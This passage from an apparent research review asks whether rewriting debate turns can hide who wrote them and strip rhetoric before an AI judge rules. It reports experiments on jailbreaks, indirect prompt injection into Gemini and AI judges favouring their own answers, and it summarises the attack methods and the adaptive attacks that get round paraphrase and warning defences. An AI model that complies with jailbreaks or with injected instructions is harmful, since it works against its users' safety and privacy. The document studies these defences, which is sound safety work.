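The 53.2% reflects everything that ties an abstract to its author, including subject, vocabulary and sentence structure. The 31.0% is what the classifier still achieves when another writer has supplied the prose. Most of that presumably comes from the subject, since researchers tend to write several papers on the same problem. When a model imitated an author's style in an abstract for somebody else's paper, the classifier named the imitated author only 0.3% of the time. Either the classifier depends heavily on topic or the imitation failed once the topic changed, and the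 experiment doesn't show which.

Popp and colleagues warn that neither figure isolates style or content, so the 22-point difference does not measure the contribution of style alone. They did not retrain the classifier on neutral abstracts, so part of the fall may come from its unfamiliarity with them. In Krishna and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, retraining removed about half of a similar fall. The 31.0% therefore probably underestimates what someone could recover from the neutral abstracts.

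The neutral abstracts also differ from the real ones in content. An author chooses which findings to put in the real abstract, while those in the neutral one depend on the outline and the model. Some of the 22 points may come from losing the author's selection, which in a debate would be a loss of substance. However, an outline drawn from an author's paper may keep some of the author's favorite terms, and the neutral abstract can then repeat them, making the author easier to identify.

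The result held for 328 other authors whose work the classifier had not seen in training. It identified the author of 41.5% of their real abstracts and 22.9% of the neutral ones. In both groups of authors, the classifier kept more than half of its accuracy on the neutral abstracts, which a different writer had produced.

### Hiding human authors

Research on authorship obfuscation looks for ways to remove a writer's style from a text, which would help people who write under a pseudonym. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well rewriting hides the author and how much meaning it keeps. They used 15,070 blog posts by ten people and 3,959 Google reviews by the nine most frequent reviewers in Illinois. A small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, rewrote the texts under three sets of instructions. The first asked for a paraphrase and did not mention style, the second asked for a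 neutral style, and the third also included a description of the author's habits that the model had written from five samples.

The first number in each cell is the F1 score, out of 100, of a classifier trained on the original texts to identify the author. The second is similarity of meaning, averaged over three embedding models. Identical texts score 1.

| Version | Blogs: identification / similarity | Reviews: identification / similarity |
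|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 / 1.00 | 76.8 / 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 36.6 / 0.75 | 29.4 / 0.79 |
| Neutral style | 24.1 / 0.69 | 22.6 / 0.75 |
| Neutralised with a style profile | 26.0 / 0.70 | 20.8 / 0.71 |

Asking for a neutral style hid the author better than asking for a paraphrase, but it also reduced similarity of meaning somewhat further, as deeper rewriting did in the formality experiments. The author profile made little difference to identification, so a rewriter in a debate would not need to study the debaters first.

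These scores come from an attacker who had never seen rewritten text. When Khan and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score rose from about 21 to 35. About a quarter of the apparent protection therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with the new style. A score of 35 is less than half the original 77, but well above the roughly 11 expected from guessing if all nine reviewers had written equally often.

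The choice of rewriter mattered more than the choice between the two neutral prompts. With the same profile-based method, another small model, MiniCPM3-4B, kept more of the meaning (0.82 on blogs and 0.89 on reviews), but the identification scores were still 49.5 and 47.9. An older method that adds random noise to the choice of words cut the identification score on blogs to 7.1 but made the text almost unreadable.

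Khan and colleagues caution that an identification score also falls when a rewriter deletes content, because what people write about helps to identify them. In their example, a blogger mentions an article on "human stupidity", and the rewrite calls it a piece about "human behavior patterns". This hides the blogger's bluntness and changes what the article was about.

Topic is less of a problem in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker had to decide whether two transcripts of telephone calls came from the same speaker. Calls by the same speaker were always about different topics, and calls by different speakers were always about the same topic, so the attacker could not succeed by matching topics. Several models, including GPT-5 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, paraphrased one transcript in each pair.

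Every paraphraser reduced the attacker's performance to about chance. GPT-4o mini, which rewrote one utterance at a time, protected speakers less than the models that rewrote longer passages. This suggests that a debate rewriter should restate a whole turn at once, since rewriting sentence by sentence preserves how the speaker divides a thought into sentences.

Protecting speakers' identities again meant losing some meaning. GPT-5 kept the most, but scored only 0.70 and 0.74 on two measures of meaning on which identical transcripts score 1. It was instructed to condense, and it cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5.6. Much of what it cut may have been filler, but Aggazzotti and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can lose nuances and sarcasm.

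Their result probably also overstates somewhat how well paraphrasing hides a speaker's identity. The attacker had not trained on paraphrased calls, and they expect that one who had might do better. The pairing of topics may also have made paraphrasing look more effective. Calls on the same topic came from different people, so an attacker who relies on subject matter once the style is gone will tend to pick the wrong answer.

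A single text often gives too little evidence to identify its author, but several texts together can give enough. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment on unedited Reddit comments in which an attacker shortlisted eight possible authors. The shortlist included the right person 2% of the time when the attacker had one comment and 93% of the time when the attacker had sixteen. Ma and colleagues argue that rewriting each text separately can leave small regularities that become visible only across a collection. They therefore generate several rewrites of each text and choose the combination that makes an author's texts look least alike.

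In the telephone calls, by contrast, paraphrasing largely stopped the attacker from improving as it got more utterances. This is encouraging for a debate of several turns, but less informative about a training run, where an attacker could learn from thousands of the same debater's rewritten turns.

### Whether a judge uses what a classifier can find

Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on 10,000 rewritten answers per model. With only ten training examples, accuracy on the open models' original answers was about 40%. A judge who reads one debate has no training examples, so a classifier's success shows that the text contains information about who wrote it but doesn't show that the judge uses that information.

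Language models seem to make little use of this signature when asked directly who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written each of 2,000 texts. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Sun and colleagues used different models and prompts, but the gap between their 97% accuracy and the 11% here is far too large for that to be the likely explanation. The texts almost certainly contained the signature, and the models didn't detect it.

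Later work finds more self-recognition, though some of it depends on crude cues such as length. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that stronger models tend to be better at recognising their own writing, partly because they label text as their own when they rate it highly. *Style, Not Self* (2026) cites an experiment in which making texts equally long removed most of Llama 3 8B's ability to tell its own texts from those of other models.

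A judge could learn to use subtler cues if developers fine-tuned it on rewritten debates whose correct answers they know, because its training would then be much like that of a fresh classifier.

A judge can also react to an author's manner without being able to name the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even without being told who wrote each answer. The paper describes this as an affinity for the model's own kind of output, which doesn't require the model to recognise the output as its own.

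To show that a judge uses a cue, an experimenter has to change only that cue and see whether the verdict changes. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, did this with questions about long stories and articles. An AI judge compared its own answer with another model's, each consisting of a chosen option and a short justification. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and had a third model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

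This small edit made the judges less likely to recognise their own answers and more likely to choose the correct one. Four additional judges became 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate on these cases. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the edited and unedited answers, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer. So the judges used wording at least a little. By contrast, the human readers in Feroz and Kunst's study showed no detectable reaction to milder synonyms.

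The size of this self-preference is in doubt. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may find the question too hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across the experiments they repeated, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

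They also reran the setup of Mahbub and Feng. Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but that was only 6.5 points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges favoured their own wrong answers less often than those of other models. The apparent reaction to an author's signature is thus mostly poor judgement on hard questions, which a rewriter can't fix.

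Mahbub and Feng also tried something closer to a debate rewriter by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the two sounded alike. If they are right, removing the differences in style made the judge rely more on its own beliefs, which resembles the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about.

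However, only the competing answer was paraphrased, so it may have lost some of its force while the judge's own answer stayed intact. Mahbub and Feng did not test rewriting both answers, as both sides of a debate would be. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study that put both answers into one style and found that self-preference fell by a third to a half.

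## Paraphrasing prompts to block jailbreaks

Research on jailbreaks directly measures how a reader reacts to a rewritten text, which we can learn little about from the authorship experiments. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. In one defence, a second model restates every prompt and the target model sees only the restatement. This is meant to remove the manipulation while keeping the request. The debate proposal has the same structure, with the judge in place of the target model. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that get the target to comply. Most also report how much worse the target answers ordinary prompts, which gives a rough idea of how much content is lost in rewriting.

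### Nonsense suffixes

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) proposed this defence in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They adapted it from image recognition, where defenders use a generative model to redraw a picture, hoping to remove any malicious changes to its pixels. The attacks were harmful requests, each followed by a machine-generated nonsense string. They expected a paraphraser to preserve the request but not to copy the string accurately enough for it to keep working. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and the paraphrases were then given to three small open models.

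| Target model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Request with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack, so there was almost no manipulation to remove. The attack's success rate on Alpaca still fell to 88%, because GPT-3.5 sometimes recognised a harmful request and refused it instead of paraphrasing it. Jain and colleagues count this as a second benefit of the defence. In a debate it would be a fault, because a rewriter that refused to restate arguments it thought were wrong would be doing the judge's job.

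Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Because of this loss, Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a separate detector has flagged. They also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can make it output a chosen string of nonsense, so the defence works better if the paraphraser stays secret.

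Paraphrasing does not always delete the nonsense string. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, read 100 paraphrased attacks on Vicuna-13B. In 83 of them, the paraphraser had turned the string into a readable instruction, usually about the format, tone or language of the answer. Yet only 12% of such attacks succeeded when Ji and colleagues paraphrased each prompt several times and took a majority vote on whether to answer. The string's power therefore lay mostly in its exact form, which the paraphrases destroyed even when they kept some of its apparent meaning. Few cases could favour rewriting more, because the harmful part of the prompt is almost entirely presentation.

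### Fluent persuasion

Debaters are more likely to use ordinary persuasive language than strings of nonsense. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tested several defences against fluent, persuasive prompts. The table gives the attack success rate over ten trials and GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of answers to ordinary questions out of 10.

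| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Summary by a prompted model | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a tuned model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |
| Telling the target to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |

Paraphrasing helped, but 60% of the attacks on GPT-4 still worked. In one example that suggests why, the paraphraser reworded each appeal in a prompt full of emotional appeals but kept them in the same order, and GPT-4 answered in detail. The tuned summariser reduced the same prompt to one line containing only the request, and GPT-4 refused.

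Much of that emotional material counts as content, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep it, but a summary can leave it out because the request is complete without it.

Zeng and colleagues built one summariser by prompting GPT-4 to output the core query of each prompt. They built the other by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, adding ordinary prompts so that it would not find harmful requests where there were none. The tuned summariser blocked far more attacks and did slightly less damage to ordinary prompts, so its advantage did not come from deleting more of every prompt. As in formality rewriting, better training improved the trade-off. The tuned summariser was trained on the kind of persuasion used in the test, but it also worked against other kinds of attack. It cut the success rate of another fluent attack on GPT-4 from 54% to 6%.

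Both summarisers still lowered GPT-4's score on ordinary questions by more than two points out of ten, compared with one point for paraphrasing. Prompts often contain requirements that a summariser can mistake for padding. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user asks for a film review in English and entirely in lower case, and the summary keeps the lower-case requirement but omits the English one. An argument contains many more details that could be mistaken for padding, and some of them may be its evidence.

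### Voting over several rewrites

Ji and colleagues tried to reduce this loss with a method they call semantic smoothing. A model makes several altered copies of the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, summarising it, translating it into French or correcting its spelling. The target model answers each copy, and another model labels each answer as compliance or refusal. The system then returns an answer with the majority label.

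The table shows results for GPT-3.5 against one kind of fluent attack. The attackers prepared their prompts against the undefended model for the first column and directly against the defended model for the second. The last column shows the share of requirements the model met on a test of following ordinary instructions.

| Treatment of the prompt | Attack prepared beforehand | Attack aimed at the defence | Instructions followed |
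|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% | 60.8% |
| One paraphrase, as in Jain and colleagues | 56% | 42% | 40.7% |
| Spelling corrected, with a vote | 62% | 50% | 55.5% |
| Paraphrased, with a vote | 50% | 38% | 50.4% |
| Summarised, with a vote | 34% | 26% | 42.5% |
| Learned mix, with a vote | 28% | 20% | 58.7% |

The spelling row serves as a control, because fluent attacks contain few spelling mistakes and correcting them leaves the persuasion in place. Even so, success against prepared attacks fell by 30 points, probably because the attackers had tuned their prompts so closely to the undefended model that almost any change weakened them. When attackers could work against the defended model, correcting the spelling made practically no difference (50% compared with 52%). The second column is therefore the better guide to what rewriting removes. There, paraphrasing with a vote blocked about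 a quarter of the attacks that would have worked, and summarising blocked half. A debater in training can also adapt to the defence, because it receives verdicts on the rewritten text.

The learned mix did best against attacks and lost little on ordinary prompts. Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the treatment for each prompt, with rewards for refusing attacks and for answering ordinary prompts correctly. They examined its choices on Vicuna, where it tended to summarise or reformat attacks and make only minor changes to other prompts. In effect, it had learned to detect attacks. A debate rewriter could do the same only by judging which turns were manipulative, and it would then rewrite one debater's words more heavily than the other's because of that judgement.

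Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) get better results still in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their method changes some characters or words of each copy at random, then has a model rewrite the damaged copy into normal text. The random changes are local, but the rewrite works from the meaning of the whole prompt, so it doesn't simply restore the original. On GPT-3.5, the method cut the success rate of two kinds of fluent attack from 56% to 12% and from 64% to 31%, while the share of ordinary instructions followed fell only from 63.2% to 61.2%. When Lin and colleagues retested semantic smoothing, the same attacks succeeded 24% and 38% of the time, and the model followed 58.7% of ordinary instructions. When the attacker worked against a model defended by the new method, the first kind of attack succeeded 16% of the time.

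These results are the strongest evidence that a defence built on rewriting can stop most fluent manipulation with only small drawbacks. They are weaker evidence about how much content a rewrite keeps. As Lin and colleagues define the method, the rewritten copies are used only to decide, by vote, whether the target model should answer. If the vote is to answer, the model receives the original question, so a request can lose detail in every rewrite and still get a full answer. A debate judge who never sees the original can't recover detail lost in rewriting. The models tested are also old, with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B among the more capable.

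The guarantee in their title is a condition on voting. Let α be the probability that one rewritten copy leads the target to refuse, let N be the number of copies, and let ε be the failure rate that the defender will accept. The vote then produces a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and an accepted failure rate of 5%, a single copy must lead to refusal about 89% of the time. With 100 copies, 62% is enough. The theorem does not show that rewriting achieves either figure for a given prompt. If a single copy leads to refusal less than half the time, voting lowers the refusal rate. With seven copies, a rate of 40% per copy falls to 29% after the vote, while a rate of 60% rises to 71%.

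A debate could use the same idea by giving several judges different restatements and taking the majority verdict. This would reduce the harm from a premise that one restatement dropped. But it would not help with a misleading appeal that most restatements kept, and might strengthen the appeal's effect on the verdict.

### A test on newer models

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested semantic smoothing on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and rewrote each one seven times, preserving its meaning. They also tested a cruder method that hides 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. The table gives attack success rates.

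| Model | No defence | Meaning-preserving rewrites | Gaps filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six | 13.33% | 16.00% | 10.66% |

On average, the meaning-preserving rewrites raised attack success by 2.67 points. Pratap and colleagues had predicted before looking at the data that the rewrites would not lower it. They argue that a fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. The measured failure illustrates the logical limit on faithful rewriting described earlier. They add that a rewrite may occasionally help the attacker by putting the request into words that the model's safety training did not cover.

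The votes fit this explanation. For a given prompt, it was usually the case that nearly all the copies led to refusal or nearly all led to compliance. If rewriting had disrupted the attacks at random, many votes would have been split.

The increase is weak evidence of harm. Pratap and colleagues report no significance test for it. Attacks succeeded in 80 of 600 attempts without the defence and 192 of 1,200 with it, and a simple comparison of these counts gives a p-value of about 0.14. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without the defence, so it could not improve them, and the average depends almost entirely on Granite and Phi-4. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, which should have made the attacks easier to block. Pratap and colleagues also did not measure how the rewriting affected ordinary prompts, so the study provides no evidence about how much content the rewriting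 removes.

The audit does show that these rewrites gave no visible protection to the two models that needed it. This is hard to reconcile with the large reductions that Ji and colleagues and Lin and colleagues reported. The kind of attack may partly explain the difference. Their attacks came from automated searches for prompts that worked on a particular model, and the spelling control suggests that such prompts are fragile. The prompts in the audit had circulated publicly among people using many models, so their success probably depended less on exact wording. A debater's rhetoric could resemble either kind. Persuasion that works on people in general should survive rewording, but rhetoric that exploits a quirk the debater discovered in one AI judge during training might not.

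However, jailbreaks do not always work through meaning alone. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, paraphrasing stopped about a third of the persuasive attacks on GPT-4. Filling in gaps halved the attack success rate on Granite, a statistically significant change, though attacks on Phi-4 appeared to succeed more often. Pratap and colleagues interpret this as noise that moves vulnerable models toward the middle, not as protection. On average, the rewrite that lost more information did better than the one designed to lose none.

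Summaries do not always help either. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested the summarising version of semantic smoothing on models that read images as well as text, using a set of attacks that hide the request in encoded form. At least one attack still worked for 81% of the harmful behaviours, and using ten summaries instead of five did not help. Refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly, from a baseline of 26% to 24%, because summarising softened phrasing that had sounded borderline. The models' decisions about harmless requests therefore depended partly on the wording.

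### Warning the reader instead

A developer can warn the target model about a text instead of rewriting it. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a single sentence telling GPT-4 that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong cut attack success from 92% to 38%. This blocked more attacks than paraphrasing or the prompted summary, though fewer than the tuned summariser. Answer quality fell by only 0.12 points because the target still received the whole prompt.

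Google DeepMind compared the two approaches on a related problem, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that a model will read while working for its user. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had another model paraphrase the retrieved text before Gemini read it. In a separate condition, they left the text alone and added a warning after it. They used three automated attacks: Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

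| Model and defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defence | 97.6% | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrase | 1% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0, paraphrase | 53.0% | 17.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, warning | 5.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0, paraphrase, attack aimed at the defence | 31.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
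| Gemini 2.0, warning, attack aimed at the defence | 8.4% | 0% | 10.8% |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing nearly eliminated two of the attacks and halved the third. The quality of Gemini's summaries of ordinary emails rose slightly, from 0.287 to 0.305 on an internal scale. Shi and colleagues caution that their emails may not have been detailed enough to reveal a loss. Summarizing is also an easy test, since a summary leaves out most of the detail.

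On Gemini 2.0, the warning was much more effective than paraphrasing. The two sets of results come from different tasks, one involving email and the other calendar entries, so they don't show that paraphrasing works less well on newer models. The comparison within the Gemini 2.0 results is fair, and the gap is widest for TAP. Once that attack could adapt, it succeeded 95.2% of the time against paraphrasing and 10.8% against the warning.

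The warning had the advantage of being specific. It told Gemini not to reveal the user's private information, which was exactly what the attacks were designed to make it do. Nobody can tell a debate judge which conclusion to avoid, so the judge's instruction would have to be more like the one from Zeng and colleagues, which named no particular harm. More than a third of the attacks still worked when that instruction was used.

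A warning's position also affects how well it works. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time when a warning describing prompt injection was in the opening instructions, and 63.4% of the time when it came after the retrieved email. This is a reason to try placing any caution about rhetoric after the transcript when prompting an AI judge.

Warnings can also make a model less useful. Ji and colleagues tested a defence that shows the target model examples of harmful requests being refused. GPT-3.5 remained almost as useful as before. But a grader who had preferred Llama-2's answers to ordinary prompts over an older model's 90.4% of the time did so only 16.2% of the time with the defence in place. A judge reminded too often to distrust rhetoric might likewise reject sound arguments that are well written.

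A warned reader is also still vulnerable to attackers who know about the warning. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines models that report a formal solver's verdict while reading notes designed to make them report a different one. Telling the model to distrust the notes and treat the solver as the authority reduced the injections' success rate from 61% to 14%. Two attacks written to get around that instruction succeeded 43% and 22% of the time. The instruction still helped, but the model always had a verified answer to consult, and a debate judge would not.

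### A request has a core, an argument has reasons

Jailbreak prompts and debate turns can both surround a central point with flattery, claims of authority and emotional appeals, and to that extent the jailbreak experiments apply to debate. They suggest that extracting the point of a turn will remove more of the persuasion than rewriting the turn phrase by phrase, which will leave much of it intact. They also suggest that rewriting works best against tricks that depend on exact wording.

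But a request has a short core that a defence can extract. *CCFC* (2025) describes a defence that reduces each prompt to a single line stating the question. *SecurityLingua* (2025) similarly trains a model to pick out the words that express a prompt's central intention. The target model needs little else to decide whether to refuse, because the story around a harmful core rarely matters.

The corresponding core of a debate turn is its conclusion, which the judge already knows. Suppose a debater writes, "As any competent engineer can see, the bridge is unsafe, because inspectors found cracks in two of its four main cables and the cracks have doubled in length since March." A summariser of the kind that blocked 98% of attacks on GPT-4 would aim to reduce this to "The bridge is unsafe," removing the evidence about the cracks along with the appeal to competent engineers. The debate rewriter has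 to delete the first clause and keep the rest, which requires a much finer distinction than separating a request from the text around it. The distinction is even harder to draw when a reason is itself an appeal to authority, such as a report that the bridge's designer has called for its closure.

The defence also relies on the target model's ability to judge the plain request. Vicuna refused 95% of the plain requests, so removing the manipulation was enough. Alpaca complied with nearly all of them, and paraphrasing hardly helped. The judge in a debate is more like Alpaca, because people propose debate for questions where judges can't tell whether a claim is true without hearing the arguments.

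The two settings also differ in how much a rewriting mistake matters. A rewriter can garble a jailbreak attempt without doing harm, because the right response is a refusal whatever the details were. Researchers therefore measure content loss on a separate set of ordinary prompts, and a method such as the learned mix can do well by treating jailbreaks and ordinary prompts differently. In a debate, the same turn may contain both manipulation and evidence, so the rewriter has to remove the manipulation while preserving the evidence in a single pass.

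*SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defence that writes five more direct versions of a prompt and scores them for risk together with the original. If the request looks more dangerous when stated plainly, the original wording was probably hiding some of the danger. In a debate, one judge could read the original transcript and another a plain restatement, and a difference between their verdicts would mark the debate for closer inspection. The difference could mean that rhetoric had swayed the first judge or that the rewriter had dropped a reason the second judge needed, and someone could compare the two versions to find out which.

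## What a rewriter changes without being asked

A judge may reach different verdicts on an argument and its restatement even if the rewriter removed no rhetoric and dropped no reason, because the rewriter may have corrected the spelling or made the text shorter or more formal. Such unrequested edits are off-target changes. News editors found them in many of ChatGPT's neutral rewrites. These changes may also explain part of the drop in answer quality after a model paraphrases ordinary prompts. How much they matter in a debate depends largely on whether they affect both sides equally.

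Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RATE*, a study of reward models. A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is, and developers use its scores in place of human ratings when they train or test other models. Reber's team wanted to know how much the score depends on a single attribute, such as length or positive sentiment. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses would not show this, because the negative ones might also contain more typos. So the team had GPT-4o flip the attribute in each response and "change *nothing* else", then measured the difference in score.

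### Edits that a second rewrite does not undo

GPT-4o often changed things it was not asked to change. One test varied whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the "It", as instructed, but also corrected every typo, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When told to make the review start with a vowel again, GPT-4o restored the "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Anyone who compared only the original and the first rewrite would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

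In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, and the second rewrite changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". The score moved by only 0.1, too little to show that a fact had changed.

Tone and length also shifted. GPT-4o lengthened a terse list of the advantages of "ssd's" and then shortened it again. The final version had tidier spelling and more explanation than the original, and it scored 0.163 on a different reward model, compared with 0.134 for the original. In a third case, an assistant had asked a user what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make the question more positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained the term. The second rewrite still explained the term instead of asking about it.

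Reber and colleagues checked for unrequested changes across a set of responses by rewriting each one to the opposite sentiment and back. The second rewrite did not restore the original spread of scores, as it would have if only the sentiment had changed.

### Comparing one rewrite with another

Their solution is to leave the original out of the comparison. Let y be a response that has the attribute, and let R be the reward model's score. The method has four steps:

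1. Rewrite y to remove the attribute, which gives y′.
2. Rewrite y′ to restore the attribute, which gives y″.
3. Calculate R(y″) − R(y′). For a response that lacked the attribute at the start, add it first, remove it second and calculate R(y′) − R(y″).
4. Average these differences over all the responses.

To see why this works, suppose that the score is a sum of two parts. Part a depends on the attribute and on things the rewriter never alters, such as the topic. Part b depends on things it may alter, such as spelling. Writing a₁ for the first part with the attribute and a₀ for the first part without it, we get

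R(y) − R(y′) = (a₁ − a₀) + (b − b′)

R(y″) − R(y′) = (a₁ − a₀) + (b″ − b′).

We want to measure the effect a₁ − a₀. In the first line, b − b′ includes the value of the corrected typos. In the second line, both texts have been through the rewriter, so b″ and b′ should be equal on average.

The method assumes that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to correct typos when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative. It also assumes that side effects add to the score without interacting with the attribute or with anything the rewriter leaves alone. Reber and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. They describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that real rewriters always meet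 them.

In an example with invented numbers, a judge gives every argument 5 points, adds 1 for a confident tone and subtracts 2 for typos.

| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Confident | Yes | 4 |
| First rewrite | Hesitant | No | 5 |
| Second rewrite | Confident | No | 6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 4 − 5 = −1, which wrongly suggests that confidence hurt the argument. The correct effect is the difference between the two rewrites, 6 − 5 = 1.

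Suppose the rewriter also adds padding when it makes a text hesitant, which lowers the score by half a point, and removes the padding when it makes the text confident again. The first rewrite then scores 4.5, and the estimate rises to 1.5. This breaks the assumption about direction. The other assumption fails if, for example, the judge rewards confidence only in arguments without typos. Confidence then added nothing to the score of the original, which has typos, but the method's estimate is still a full point.

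Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. The true effect of the vowel should stay near zero, and the double-rewrite estimate did, while the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the typos increased. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. Both estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as they made long reviews more likely to be positive. The second rewrite therefore helps most when the rewriter's side effects are large and one group of texts has more to correct.

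Some of their published samples show how the method can fail. Asked to make a sentence about treatment options for anxiety less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make this more helpful, it offered to assist and asked for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, while comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a more plausible gain of 0.117. The two rewrites had different side effects because the first deleted information that the second could not recover.

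### When one rewriter restates both sides

In a debate with a rewriter, the judge also compares one rewritten text with another. If the rewriter corrects the spelling and evens out the formatting on both sides, neither gains an advantage. This is a reason to restate every turn, including those that are already neutral. Restating only the turns that a detector flags would introduce corrections and losses into one side's text but not the other's.

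If a rewriter drops one piece of evidence from each side, the side effects may cancel and the contest may remain fair, but the judge has less to go on. Side effects also cancel only on average. Reber and colleagues averaged over thousands of responses, whereas a judge rules on one debate at a time, and a premise lost by chance hurts whichever debater needed it. Over a long training run, such accidents should affect both sides about equally. A consistent difference between the sides would not even out, and the debaters could learn to exploit it.

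Such a difference can arise because the rewriter edits the two sides differently, or because the same edit helps one side more than the other.

### What changes when models rewrite arguments

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) measured how language models change arguments when rewriting them. The study applied 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness to texts from three collections. The first contains 86 university students' essays about self-driving cars, each in three successive drafts, the second 402 student essays on various topics, and the third 89 very short arguments in English and German. The study used six models but excluded two whose output was barely legible.

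The models had instructions to improve the arguments, not neutralise them, so they made some changes that a neutral rewriter would have no reason to make. The table shows the average changes for the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose prompt included three example revisions.

| Measure | Self-driving cars, first drafts | Self-driving cars, final drafts | Student essays | Very short arguments |
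|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | −25% | −37% | −5% | +40% |
| Average word length | +26% | +25% | +24% | +18% |
| Reading ease | −41% | −41% | −43% | −44% |
| Sentences classed as premises, per text | −4.9 | −8.9 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| Causal links | −54% | −58% | −60% | −92% |
| Conditional links | −87% | −78% | −86% | −100% |
| Explanatory links | −55% | −69% | −70% | −83% |

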